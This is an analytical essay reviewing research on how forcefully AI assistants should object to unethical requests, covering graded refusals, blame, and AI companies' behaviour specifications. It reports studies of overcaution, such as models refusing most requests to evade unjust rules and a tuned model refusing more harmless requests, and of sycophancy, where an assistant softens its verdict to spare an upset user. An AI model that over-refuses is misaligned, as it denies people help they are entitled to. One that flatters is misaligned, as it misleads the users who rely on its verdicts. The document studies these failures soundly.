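The second reply could come from either of two faults. If the assistant would tell the calmer man that the letter is a forgery and could cost the new landlord money, then it changed its verdict to spare the first man's feelings. That is sycophancy, even though neither man got his letter. If it would tell both men that there is nothing wrong with the plan, it has misjudged forgery, which needs a different fix. One reply therefore can't always show which fault an assistant has.

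Another way to run the comparison is to have the new landlord describe the same letter and ask whether the tenant did wrong by writing it. Wang and Koch cite earlier research in which models took different sides of the same moral conflict depending on who asked. If an assistant tells the landlord he was deceived but tells the tenant that everybody does it, it has no view of its own about the letter.

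This only works if the facts stay fixed, and in real conversations they often change. An upset user may mention that he will be sleeping in his car from Monday. That fact could reasonably affect how the assistant judges him, but his anger at being refused is not a reason to think better of the forgery. People tend to express both in the same message, so an assistant that softens its verdict afterwards should be able to name the fact that changed it.

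An assistant that tries to be tactful can hedge its objection so heavily that the user doesn't notice it, or leave it out altogether. The assistant should be judged by what the user would reasonably conclude from the whole reply. It fails if it would warn a calm user that a letter is dishonest but gives an angry user the finished letter without comment, because the angry user will probably take the silence as approval.

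## What besides severity should change the strength?

Two people can ask for the same landlord's reference and deserve different replies. One may have his old landlord's permission while the other doesn't, or one may be asking for the first time and the other for the fifth, after four refusals. The evidence on such differences is uneven. Some comes from experiments, but much comes from people saying what they would want to know before judging a robot's reply.

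### Doubt about what the user intends

An assistant should object less strongly when it is unsure whether a request is unethical. An applicant who asks for help writing a reference from his old landlord may be forging it, or the landlord may have agreed to sign whatever he drafts. If the landlord has agreed, replying "Forging a reference is dishonest" insults an honest man. If the applicant is forging the letter, asking whether the landlord has agreed does little harm, because the assistant can still refuse once he answers. A designer can estimate how much weaker the objection should be from the chance that the user is innocent and how much harm each mistake would do.

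The assistant should drop blame first, because blame concerns the user's motives, which the assistant is least able to see. It can still comment on the act if it does so conditionally, as in "If he hasn't agreed to this, it would be forgery." It can also hold off on helping without blaming the user. Suppose a user has his aunt's bank password and asks only how to transfer her savings. He may have legal authority to manage her money, so the assistant has no grounds for calling him a thief, but it could reasonably wait to help until it knows more.

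People seem to mind when a machine misreads someone. In the online experiment with Riley and the robot, Mott and colleagues asked all 200 participants what else they would want to know in a real workplace. One person wondered how the robot would tell a genuine worry that Sam was cheating from an unfair remark about his ability. Another thought Riley seemed "a bit of a jokester" and that the robot had missed it. A third said they would look for another job if a robot couldn't recognise a prank when someone used the word "prank". In Mott's separate survey of 40 people about sexist remarks, one man wrote that people normally correct each other "under the mutual presumption of good faith", and that impoliteness may be appropriate when there is evidence that someone has broken it.

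Jackson and Williams found that asking the wrong clarifying question about an unclear request can suggest that the machine is willing to help. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) describes a way to avoid this. If an order is unclear and the robot finds every reading of it forbidden, it says so instead of asking which one the speaker meant. People thought the robot was more intelligent when it worked this way.

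### Rules that don't deserve obedience

An assistant should object less strongly, and often not at all, when the rule a user wants to get around is unjust. Suppose a landlord refuses to rent to families, and a pregnant woman asks how to keep her pregnancy quiet until she has signed the lease. The landlord's rule is unjust, so the assistant can't base an objection on it. The assistant can still warn her that the landlord may make trouble later, because warning her about consequences doesn't imply that she is doing wrong.

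In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models make this distinction. They identified four kinds of reason for breaking a rule: nobody had the authority to impose it, its content is unjust or absurd, someone is applying it unfairly, or the rule is good but should allow an exception in this case. They combined these reasons and a control group of just rules with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, then wrote 1,290 requests in the voice of ordinary users. Each user wanted help with the forbidden act itself, not with a complaint or a legal challenge.

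Automated checks kept only cases where the injustice was obvious to a politically moderate reader without any argument and the user's method gave the model no separate reason to refuse. Forgery counted as such a reason, so the false reference would not have qualified.

Pattison and colleagues found that 18 model versions from seven families declined 75.4% of requests to get round a bad rule. The models declined about 96% of the time when the rule was just, so they did make some distinction. These figures count replies that only offered sympathy or suggested a lawyer as declining, though seeing a lawyer may sometimes be good advice. Many requests also called for knowledge that could be dangerous in other hands, such as how to get past a security system. With those requests excluded, the models still declined 59.6% of the time.

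Making models more willing to help would not solve this. Grok 4 helped users evade bad rules most often, at 58%, but it also helped a third of the users who wanted to evade rules that were just. The GPT-5.4 models helped with only 8% to 11% of the requests to evade bad rules. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the figures may be out of date.

The models discussed whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5% of the bad-rule cases, and more than half of the replies that declined included such a discussion. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often recognise that a rule is questionable and refuse anyway. This probably overstates how often that happens. A reply counted as engaging even if it concluded that the rule was fine, and human reviewers thought the automated judge counted replies as engaging too readily. A model might also agree that a rule is unjust but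 refuse because the user could get into legal trouble. The judge found that about 70% of the unhelpful replies mentioned some separate harm, though Pattison and colleagues suspect that this figure is too high.

The study measured help rather than tone, but it fairly clearly implies that a model has no reason to disapprove of someone for breaking a rule it considers indefensible. If the model still declines to help the pregnant woman, it should give its actual reason, such as the risk to her tenancy, rather than lecture her about respecting the landlord's policy. Real cases will often be less clear because the assistant hears only the user's account of the rule. When reasonable people would disagree about the rule, the assistant should probably do no more than state a concern.

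### Asking again

Several participants in the online robot study wanted to know about Riley's past behaviour. One wrote that a history of improper requests would justify a harsher reply, but that for a first offence "a politer response would make more sense." Mott and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. Others asked whether the robot would keep to its answer under pressure or "switch or submit". However, no participant saw or rated a reply to a repeated request.

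Repetition rules out some innocent explanations. Suppose a rental applicant keeps asking for a reference letter in his old landlord's name. Once the assistant has explained that the landlord must agree to the letter, the applicant can't plausibly say he didn't know. The assistant can then replace "Has he perhaps agreed?" with "I won't write this without his agreement." This objection is stronger, but it doesn't blame the applicant, and it's hard to see why it should. Even if he asks five times, he is still asking for only one forged letter, and some people ask again because the first refusal was vague.

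The assistant shouldn't change its answer to a repeated request unless the request contains new information. If a robot eventually gives in, like the one Briggs and Scheutz built, people learn to keep asking.

### Authority and role

A rebuke from a manager means something different from the same rebuke from a colleague. Sixteen of the 200 participants mentioned the power the organisation might give the robot over its workers, and 17 were concerned about the robot's ability to enforce its designers' norms. One participant wanted to know whether it could dock people's pay. Mott and colleagues suggest that harsh wording may itself imply that the speaker has power over the listener. An assistant without such power should avoid sounding as if it does.

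Workplace research also gives a reason for restraint. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016), in *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?*, ran three experiments on people who object to something unethical at work. Participants recalled a real incident, read about someone who refused to take part in a biased hiring task, or worked in a virtual team where one member refused an assignment because of child labour. Participants tended to see objectors as less warm than people who went along, but the difference was smaller when the objector was senior. They expected senior people to take a stand and junior ones to comply, and were more inclined to punish junior objectors, for example with insults or unfriendliness.

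A chatbot has no rank, so users may well react coldly to its objections. This is a reason to word them carefully, but it hardly justifies staying silent, because a chatbot, unlike a junior employee, has no career to protect.

People also disagree about who is entitled to object. In Mott's survey, some thought everyone on a team should speak up about wrongdoing, while others left it to leaders. One man thought every person on the team should speak up, but that someone who had paid for a robot wouldn't want it to challenge his beliefs. He might mind a first-person refusal less than a rebuke.

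Sometimes a company or school gives the assistant a definite role. Wen, Han and Williams (2022), in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, built a system that works out a robot's duties from its relationships. One of its rules, in simplified notation, is

$$\text{TakingExam}(s) \wedge \text{Teacher}(r, s) \Rightarrow \text{Forbidden}(r \text{ gives } s \text{ the answer})$$

where $r$ is the robot and $s$ the student. If both conditions on the left hold, the robot may not give the answer. It can then refuse without a reason, mention the exam, mention its duty as a teacher, or mention both.

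Wen and colleagues showed 120 people videos of such refusals in an office, an exam room, a machine shop and a conference room. They measured trust, people's confidence that they understood the robot, and how intelligent it seemed. They concluded that how well each kind of explanation works depends on a detailed understanding of the listener, so the study doesn't favour one kind for every role.

An assistant's role mainly affects which reason it should give for objecting. A school's tutoring assistant can say that it doesn't give out answers during an exam, whereas a general assistant may not know that there is an exam. The role may also affect how strongly the assistant should object. Wen and Williams suggest that misstating how wrong something is might be a more serious fault in a robot teacher than in a robot tour guide.

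The user's relationship to the person who would be harmed does affect how wrong the act is. *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* predicted with high accuracy how wrong 1,320 Americans would find various actions, using the duties that people expect in different relationships, such as care between siblings. So when the assistant judges how wrong the request is, it should take into account that the savings belong to the user's aunt, who may have trusted him with the password.

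### Who else might find out

About 20 of the 200 participants asked what data the robot collected or who would see it. Some asked whether it would tell Sam or a supervisor about Riley's request. One thought recording people would deter them from asking for the wrong things. Another wanted employees to get "ample warning" about monitoring, "rather than cold responses to each request".

An objection, however politely worded, is more threatening if the assistant might report the user. Suppose an employee asks for help with an expense claim through an account that his employer can read. If the assistant replies "This is fraud", it has put an accusation on record, perhaps because it misunderstood a receipt. The assistant therefore has reason to use milder wording when a report is possible, especially if the facts are uncertain. It should also be truthful about who can read the conversation, if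 it knows.

Wen and Williams point out that people lose more face when they are corrected in front of others, although adding ten onlookers matters less when there are already 102 than when there are two. They also point out that victims may not want a robot to speak for them, since this can make them look unable to defend themselves. In a group chat, an assistant might do better to decline briefly and leave the rest to the people involved.

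None of these studies tested whether people react differently to the same objection when it might lead to a report. The participants also imagined a robot that already controlled people's pay, which may have made them more suspicious. Even so, Mott and colleagues conclude that designers should prioritize surveillance and privacy concerns over finding the ideal tone, and Wen and Williams worry about robots "norm policing".

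### Gender and culture

In the 2020 experiment by Jackson, Williams and Smith, how much people liked a robot that objected depended partly on its gender and their own. Hanson and colleagues draw on this work to warn that a robot that closely follows people's expectations of politeness may reinforce sexist stereotypes. If people expect a female-sounding assistant to be meek, training it on their ratings will make it meek. One of Mott's participants predicted that people would find the same reply more aggressive from Pepper, which they tend to see as female, than from Nao, which they tend to see as male.

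Gender therefore affects how forceful an objection seems, but it isn't a good reason to change the objection. A company that offers several voices could test whether listeners judge the same sentence differently in each voice, but keep the wording the same regardless. Winkle and colleagues have studied robots designed to break gender norms when they answer sexist abuse, and have compared reactions across cultures.

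Culture is a better reason to change the wording, because the same sentence can be ordinary in one place and rude in another. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for direct, formal objections comes almost entirely from North Americans. In *Assessing the Similarity of Injunctive Norm Profiles across Different Social Roles*, Buchtel, Ma and Guan (2019) compared how people in the United States and China think one should treat others of different closeness and status. The relationship mattered in both countries, with some evidence that it mattered more in China. A blunt reply that suits an American user may therefore seem more out of place to a Chinese user, depending on whether they see the assistant as a servant, an expert or a friend.

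An assistant usually doesn't know where a user comes from, and guessing from a name would be unreliable and possibly insulting. It can more safely go by how formally the user writes. Neither the user's origin nor their formality affects whether the new landlord would be deceived.

### Users in distress

Criticism may do the most harm to people who are already ashamed or desperate. If someone asks about ways to hurt themselves, telling them it's wrong could make them feel worse without helping them. In this case, the assistant should leave out the moral objection but still withhold dangerous information.

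In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) designed refusals for such situations using methods from counselling and crisis support. Each refusal has four parts: a clear but supportive "no", a small step to calm or help the person, details of outside help, and a short, encouraging close. The refusals cover self-harm, drugs, weapons, violence and sexual crimes. Those for the last three put more emphasis on responsibility to other people, so a supportive reply can still contain an objection when somebody else is at risk.

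They tried to get Qwen 3.5 27B to answer like this with a long set of instructions and, separately, with further training on about 7,000 examples. A larger model then graded the replies to 500 requests.

| Version | Refused | Mentioned outside help | Use of psychological methods (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 91% | 65% | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| PsychoSafe instructions | 96% | 95% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
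| Further training | 100% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.4 |

The improvement with the new instructions is less impressive than it looks, because the grader rewarded what the instructions told the model to do. Barmina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the replies helped anyone. The new instructions also made the model more cautious in general. On a separate test, it refused 24% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 12%.

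The model with further training often gave a standard crisis reply regardless of the user's situation, and it assumed intentions and feelings without enough evidence. In some cases it mistook victims or witnesses for perpetrators and encouraged them to reflect on their morals when they needed practical guidance. These mistakes matter for any assistant that objects, and a gentle tone doesn't make up for them.

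A user's distress should change the response less when the plan would harm somebody else. If the man who needs a flat is sleeping in his car, the assistant can leave out any comment on his honesty and spend more of the reply on other ways to find housing. It still has to tell him that it won't write as his old landlord.

### Requests that are both wrong and impossible

Suppose the man with his aunt's password asks an assistant with no internet access to log in and transfer the money. The assistant could truthfully say "I can't access bank accounts", which would probably annoy him less than a moral refusal, since technical refusals did better than ethical ones in the votes Pasch analysed. But this answer also suggests that the assistant would make the transfer if it could, so he may look for one that can.

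Hanson and colleagues designed their experiment with the cup and the sleeping woman to test this kind of case. The orders varied in difficulty as well as in wrongness. When the robot gave a practical reason, it put its chance of failure at 10% for pushing the cup, 50% for dropping it and 100% for throwing it. The 97 participants made 291 choices between the robot's replies:

| Preferred refusal | Choices |
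|---|---|
| Moral reason only | 132 |
| Moral and practical reasons | 126 |
| No reason | 20 |
| Practical reason only | 13 |

Task difficulty did not affect these choices. The data were thousands of times more likely if difficulty had no effect than if it had one.

Participants disagreed about whether to add the practical reason. Some thought it weakened the moral one, and one wrote that the robot's throwing ability "should not be the decisive factor". Others thought adding it would discourage the person from asking again, or that people ought to know what the robot can do. The researchers had told everyone about the robot's abilities beforehand, so participants learned little from the practical reason. A user who doesn't know what his assistant can do might welcome it more.

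The choices support giving the moral reason whenever there is one, but they don't show that the assistant must give it harshly. The assistant could tell the nephew, "I won't help move your aunt's money without her agreement." It can then add that it can't use bank websites if he may need to know, perhaps because he also wants help with his own account.

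## Should an AI assistant ever blame a user?

A man who wants to move his elderly aunt's savings before she or the bank notices is planning a serious wrong. An assistant should refuse to help him and tell him why. It's less clear that the assistant should also blame him, for example by asking "What kind of person does this to an old woman?" He probably deserves blame if any user does, but the assistant may not be the right one to deliver it, and blame might achieve no more than a plain statement about the theft.

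### What blame adds to "this is wrong"

"Taking her savings is wrong" would be true no matter who was planning to take them. Blame adds something about this particular man, and the four kinds of theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagree about what it adds.

Some philosophers think blame is a judgement about a person, such as that they have shown ill will towards someone. Such judgements sting because people care what others think of their motives. An assistant can easily write a sentence with this content, such as "You care more about the money than about her." The philosopher Gary Watson objected that this account turns people who blame into "moral clerks" who record faults from a distance, but that distance might be good in an assistant.

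Others, following P. F. Strawson, think blame requires an emotion such as resentment or indignation. George Sher replies that people can blame the emperor Nero for burning Rome without feeling anything. If blame does require emotion, an assistant can blame someone only if it has emotions, and nobody has established that it does. If it told the nephew "I'm disgusted with you", it might be objecting to dishonesty by claiming a feeling it doesn't have.

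T. M. Scanlon holds that blaming someone means judging that he has damaged a relationship and changing one's attitudes and intentions towards him as a result. An assistant can do something like this by becoming more guarded for the rest of the conversation. But the relationship at stake is mainly the nephew's with his aunt. Scanlon extends his account to strangers by arguing that all rational agents stand in a moral relationship to one another, but it's an open question whether an assistant is part of that relationship.

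The fourth group defines blame by its function, such as protesting against a wrong or demanding an answer for it. Angela Smith argues that protest needs no particular emotion, so an assistant's words come closest to blame on this account. "I won't help take her money" could be a protest on the aunt's behalf. Demanding an answer is harder for an assistant, because whoever demands one is expected to weigh it. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, in a discussion of people who blame robots, describes blame as communication that requires similar capacities on both sides. The nephew could explain himself to an assistant, but it's doubtful that the assistant could forgive him.

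### The Confucian case for rebukes

Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, argue that robots should be willing to blame people even when this is impolite. They start from the Confucian idea that a person's duties come from roles such as parent, teacher or friend. In this view, someone who sees a friend going wrong and only tries to please him has failed as a friend, and Confucius distrusted "a clever tongue and fine appearance". They argue that a robot that works closely with people takes on some of a friend's duties, including the duty to rebuke.

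The rebuke is meant to work through shame. The early Confucian philosopher Mencius thought that everyone is born with a "heart of shame" that can grow into the virtue of righteousness. When a robot blames someone for an improper request, that person may blush, sweat or feel their heart race. Zhu and colleagues suggest that over many encounters, people could learn to examine their own conduct, until self-blame replaces the robot's blame. Zhu and colleagues also want the rebuke to come early. Wang Fuzhi, a seventeenth-century Confucian, held that a slightly selfish desire recedes if blame follows immediately. An AI assistant is well placed to object early, since users often tell it about a plan before anyone has carried it out.

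Much of this argument supports objecting, but not blaming in particular. A friend can object by telling the nephew, "That's her money, and she'll need it." Confucius's remark about clever tongues is a warning against flattery, and this objection isn't flattery. The case for blame itself rests on the claim about shame, which Zhu and colleagues offer as a hypothesis for future experiments.

Confucians also attach conditions to blame that a general-purpose chatbot will often fail to meet. They recommend blaming a friend only when one expects it to make him reflect. They also think moral concern should be strongest in close relationships and weaker towards strangers, and most users are closer to strangers. Zhu and colleagues cite research by Kronrod and colleagues in which direct assertions worked better on people who already thought an issue important, and polite language worked better on people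 who weren't yet convinced, a group that presumably includes a man planning to rob his aunt.

In *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, Elder is sympathetic to the Confucian view but shows how easily shame can backfire. Some students treat a teacher's criticism of a draft essay as a personal attack and revise very little. When the comments came from software, students rewrote much more and were less resentful. People who learned a language with a robot tutor made more mistakes early on but improved more in the long run, perhaps because they were less afraid of embarrassment. Elder suggests that a machine can fill a teacher's role without seeming like a person judging the student. Elder thinks robot rebukes could therefore encourage a more reflective kind of shame, in which people measure themselves against an ideal.

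These examples concern essays and vocabulary, and as Elder acknowledges, moral learning may work differently. If they carry over, they seem to count against blame. Students apparently used the software's criticism of their writing because they didn't feel that anyone was criticising them. An assistant that called the nephew despicable would lose that advantage.

Confucian writers also care about what people are ashamed of. Confucius thought nobody should be ashamed of poor clothes or poor food. The man who wants a forged reference may already be ashamed of having fallen behind with his rent, and "You should be ashamed" could easily make him more ashamed of being poor but no more ashamed of lying.

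### Honesty and respect for the victim

A simpler argument for blame is that mild language about a grave wrong is dishonest. Wen and Williams's mathematical model of a robot's replies includes a penalty for dishonesty, which grows with the gap between how severe a wrong is and how severe the reply makes it seem. An assistant that called emptying the aunt's account "not ideal" would incur a large penalty. But the penalty also applies to exaggeration. An assistant that says "This is theft, and it could leave her with nothing" is already honest about the severity of the act, and judging the nephew's character wouldn't make the reply more honest.

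Respect for the aunt requires the assistant to mention her and what she stands to lose, but it doesn't seem to require blaming her nephew. On the protest account, someone who blames him is standing up for her, and an assistant that only cites its usage policy treats her as if she didn't matter. Wen and Williams add that seeing a wrongdoer called out might benefit everyone emotionally, especially if the victims are present. But the aunt doesn't see a private chat. She benefits if her nephew gives up the plan, and it's far from clear that shaming him makes this more likely.

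Someone who already condemns himself may need even less blame. Smith argues that when a wrongdoer reproaches himself and is trying to change, other people may have no reason to blame him further. For example, a nephew who writes that he nearly took the money last night and feels sick about it doesn't need an assistant to tell him how he ought to feel.

### Who is an assistant to judge?

People who resent blame often ask, "Who are you to judge me?" They are questioning what philosophers call standing, the eligibility to blame someone. Philosophers commonly describe three ways to lack it: the wrong may be none of the blamer's business, the blamer may be a hypocrite, or the blamer may be complicit in the wrong.

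The nephew asked the assistant to take part in the theft, so he can hardly object that it is none of the assistant's business. Whether the assistant is hypocritical or complicit depends on what it has done. An assistant that writes false references for some users is in a poor position to shame others for wanting one. If it has just explained how to avoid the bank's fraud alerts, it has contributed to the theft it is condemning.

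Ghezae, Yang and Yu, in *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame*, ran five studies with 1,316 Americans, who read about one person blaming another. Participants thought blamers who had broken the same rule had much less standing to blame, but they generally gave the benefit of the doubt to blamers who had never faced the situation. In one story, a poor man steals from the supermarket where he works to support his family. Among colleagues who had never stolen, participants gave a wealthy one about as much standing to blame him as a poor one.

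An assistant has never needed a flat or owed rent, so by analogy it might get the benefit of the doubt too, but all the blamers in these studies were human. Blamers with no relevant experience were 44 points ahead of rule-breakers for plain wrongs such as cheating on a partner, but only 25 points ahead in complicated cases such as stealing to support a family. In the complicated cases, participants didn't expect blame from people without relevant experience to be detectably more effective than blame from rule-breakers.

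*Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?* (Yaure, 2025) argues that standing matters only as evidence of whether blame is accurate and proportionate. Suppose a man shouts from his porch that a married neighbour is at fault for not putting the rubbish out. She can fairly reply that it's none of his business, because he doesn't know how the couple divide their chores. Now suppose a foreign student of politics has studied a party closely and correctly blames its leader for treating a member unfairly. The student has no stake in the matter, but Yaure sees no clear reason to call the blame inappropriate.

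If Yaure is right, an assistant doesn't need special standing to blame the nephew, as long as it gets the facts and the severity right. *A.I. and the Second-Person Standpoint* applies the philosopher Stephen Darwall's view that moral demands depend on mutual recognition, and argues that current AI is incapable of it. On that view, however, an assistant's blame could lack authority even if it were accurate.

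Even if Yaure's argument succeeds, an assistant usually knows about as much as the man on the porch. Yaure says blame is accurate only if the act is wrong, the blamer has identified who did it, and that person is morally responsible for it. An assistant can rarely check whether a user is morally responsible. If a swindler is emptying the aunt's account and her nephew has panicked, secretly moving her money could still be a bad idea, but it would be unjust to call him a thief.

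### Who answers for a false accusation?

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr points out that someone who makes a statement owes it to the listener to say something that is true and that there is good reason to believe. If the statement turns out to be false, the speaker owes the listener an apology or an excuse. When a chatbot makes the statement, it isn't clear who has which obligations.

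One common view is that the company speaks through the chatbot, much as a client speaks through a lawyer. Löhr accepts this for a purchase made through a voice assistant, where the shop owes the customer the goods. He rejects it for most conversation with an assistant that keeps learning from its user, because the company cannot predict or control each remark. If such an assistant wrongly says the sun is shining, he thinks it would be odd to resent the manufacturer. He concludes that people must either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots or deny that chatbots really speak, and he prefers to extend it.

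Löhr's argument is weaker for blame than for statements about the weather. A company can't foresee every accusation its assistant will make, but it can decide whether to train the assistant to accuse people at all, and it is responsible for that decision. Löhr himself expects companies to answer for racist remarks by their chatbots.

If the assistant wrongly calls the panicked nephew a thief, someone owes him an apology. *Chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, argues that a chatbot can't give a genuine one, because an apology requires the speaker to accept responsibility for its conduct and to have attitudes about it, such as regret. An assistant that blames people would therefore risk wronging them in a way it can't properly put right.

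Magnus and colleagues also explain why an ordinary statement is less troubling. Even if a chatbot can't literally assert anything, users can treat its output as a claim about the world and decide whether to believe it. The nephew can check whether moving the money would be theft without settling what kind of thing the assistant is, whereas "I'm ashamed of you" leaves him only the assistant's supposed feelings to check. The assistant can also correct its claim about theft if it has misunderstood.

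### One judge for millions of people

A person who blames too readily affects a limited circle, where others may disagree, but a popular AI assistant repeats the same mistakes wherever it is used. Suppose a million users a year make requests that suggest they are planning a theft, and 95% of them really are. An assistant that blamed them all would falsely accuse 50,000 people a year.

An assistant that blames users might also make them too ready to adopt its standards. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes assistants that acted as moral arbiters, telling users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating and careers. Users often replied "you're right" or "I'll do it", and adopted the assistant's standards without doing their own moral reasoning.

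An assistant that avoids blame can still influence a user's moral views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers had a chatbot try to change people's judgments of how immoral an event was, in conversations of about five minutes. They told it to use questions and comparisons, "without judging the user". Unlike questions designed to secretly change a user's mind, open criticism at least shows him that the assistant has taken a position, so he can argue with it.

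The worry about scale is therefore strongest where reasonable people disagree, such as about how to spend money or whom to date. Few people would object to a company's assistant telling everyone that it's wrong to steal from an aunt. False accusations are a separate problem, and they arise even when no one disputes the moral rule.

### Condemning the theft without condemning the nephew

Nearly all these objections apply more strongly to judging the person than to judging the act. An assistant can condemn an act very strongly without judging the person. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) includes a scale for chatbots' moral comments, mostly about people who have treated the user badly. "That was unfair" is a plain judgement and "completely wrong" is a stronger one, but both are about conduct. Only the top level also covers character, with phrases such as "people like that".

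The table applies the same distinction to the nephew.

| What the assistant wants to convey | Condemning the act | Blaming the person |
|---|---|---|
| How serious it is | "This is theft, and it could leave her unable to pay for care." | "Only a monster would do this." |
| The breach of trust | "If she gave you the password so you could help her, this would betray her trust." | "You never deserved her trust." |
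| That his debts are no excuse | "Owing money doesn't make her savings yours." | "You're just making excuses." |
| What should happen now | "If any money has already gone, telling the bank quickly gives her the best chance of getting it back." | "You should be ashamed of yourself." |

The sentences in the middle column make a severe reply when combined with a refusal. They name the crime and the victim, and they give the nephew no reason to think the assistant is merely following a rule. The sentences in the right column add claims about his character and motives that the assistant can't support, but no information about the theft or how to prevent it.

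A user may feel blamed even if the assistant criticizes only his plan. Calling the plan theft suggests something about him, and on the protest account, the refusal alone might already count as blame. The wording still matters, because it lets him drop the plan without first accepting that he is a bad person.

Some tests of language models don't make this distinction. The grading instructions in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) count a reply as assigning blame or fault if it even hints that the user's action was wrong, or advises the user to stop. That is reasonable in a test of whether models avoid all criticism, but training an assistant to score low on this measure of blame would also train it not to mention the theft.

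An assistant should probably judge the person in one situation, which is when that person asks it to. Suppose the nephew took the money a year ago, describes what happened in detail, and asks, "Was I in the wrong?" Discussing only the act in general would dodge his question. The assistant could answer, "Yes. You knew it was hers and you took it, and you owe her the money and an apology." This is blame in the sense of a judgement, and the money and apology are for the aunt, not the assistant. The assistant needn't show anger or contempt, and it can revise its answer if he then mentions a fact that warrants it.

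## How could a graded policy be written down?

AI companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and they train the models to match. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its assistant, Claude. Microsoft released a draft code of conduct in September 2026. A company that wanted its assistant to object more strongly to worse requests could add a passage to such a document, build a scoring formula into training, or do both.

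### Limits without a scale

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* states that refusals should never be preachy, and that an assistant turning down an illegal request should not shame the user for asking. Much of the guidance consists of sample replies marked as compliant or as violations. When a user asks for racist jokes, the compliant reply declines, gives a short reason and offers other jokes. OpenAI rejects a reply that begins "I can't in good conscience condone racism" as judgemental and preachy. It even faults "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" as a reply to a user who wants a graphic sex scene, because the tone might seem judgemental.

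The same text limits flattery. The assistant may sympathise with a user's opinion, but it should not change its own position just to agree, and it may not tell white lies to make someone feel better.

Within these limits, objections don't get stronger as requests get more severe, and in some of the samples they get weaker. A user who wants racist jokes gets a reason, which is the fourth step of the ladder, while a user who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen gets only "Sorry, I can't help with that", which is the first. OpenAI prefers a plain refusal when someone makes a criminal purpose clear, and an explanation is probably of little use to someone planning a poisoning. But the samples don't apply this consistently. When a user says he likes to taunt a schoolmate for being gay and asks for new taunts, the compliant reply still offers to help him find kinder ways to get laughs.

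The document does suit a graded policy in one respect, because OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority. The ban on helping with crime is at the top level, so nobody can lift it. The guidance against preachy refusals is at the lowest level, so even the context of a conversation can override it. An applicant can get brutally frank criticism of his own cover letter if he asks for it, but he can't get a forged reference, whatever tone he requests. OpenAI has therefore already separated the decision to help from much of the wording.

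On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It was the eighth version since May 2024, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules and left the model to adapt to each user's preferences. Objectivity remains a firmer default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that users can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want this just because it thinks they would like the answer, a distinction close to the one between tact and sycophancy.

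The new version also has a warning, now in the chapter on human agency, against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture. Under the heading of care, the model should consider people who appear in its work or rely on the result. The new landlord who receives a reference is one of these people.

One of the new examples comes closer to a graded response. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, a user who once asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts both placing the order at once and firmly refusing as violations. The compliant reply asks whether he means this as an exception or would rather wait a little before deciding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a similar passage about a user who may later regret an angry email. The model can help him reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what he will conclude as a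 decision he has already made.

Both cases belong near the second step of the ladder, and in both the main concern is the user's own regrets. They don't show how much firmer the model should be when the mistake would harm someone else. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. This is a serious fault for a graded policy, because the ends of the scale are easy to write and a model needs examples from the middle.

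Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, gives the model more room for judgement. It lists lecturing people who haven't asked for moral guidance among the familiar failures of over-caution, along with adding needless caveats and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". If it declines all or part of a task, it should say so, though it need not give its reasons, and it must not pass off a deliberately weakened result as its best work. Anthropic compares Claude in this position to a conscientious objector. The comparison fits "I won't write this" better than "I can't", which is how most of OpenAI's sample refusals begin, even where the model plainly could. But Anthropic doesn't set out degrees of objection either.

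THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Those provisions determine when a model must stop, but not whether it should add that the request was dishonest. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans a revision to guide development from 2027.

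### The question OpenAI forbids

A hedged question such as "Has your old landlord agreed to put his name to this?" is the mildest objection on the ladder. OpenAI's 2025 text seems to rule it out, because it says the assistant should never ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to help them. If a user's intent is unclear and nothing else forbids the task, the text says the assistant should normally assume the best and comply.

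OpenAI illustrates this with a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The assistant should do the calculation, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the assistant asks whether he intends to build the bomb. If he has already said that he is building one and needs to buy enough explosive, the assistant should refuse to do the same calculation. Refusing hardly prevents anything, since he can find the formula in any textbook, but OpenAI's reason is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

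There are good reasons to ban such questions, since a guilty user can lie and an innocent one may feel accused. But the landlord question concerns a fact rather than a motive, and an honest applicant can answer it in one word. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI encourages clarifying questions when a wrong assumption would have serious consequences. Because the applicant's answer would determine whether the assistant helps, it isn't clear which of the two instructions should apply here.

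An assistant could avoid the conflict by including its assumption in the reply, as in "Here's a draft for your old landlord to check and sign." For trivial questions, OpenAI similarly prefers that the assistant state an assumption the user can correct. An honest applicant gets his letter at once without being questioned. The weakness is that a dishonest applicant gets it too, although he has been told that the landlord needs to approve it.

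### How training can reward partial help

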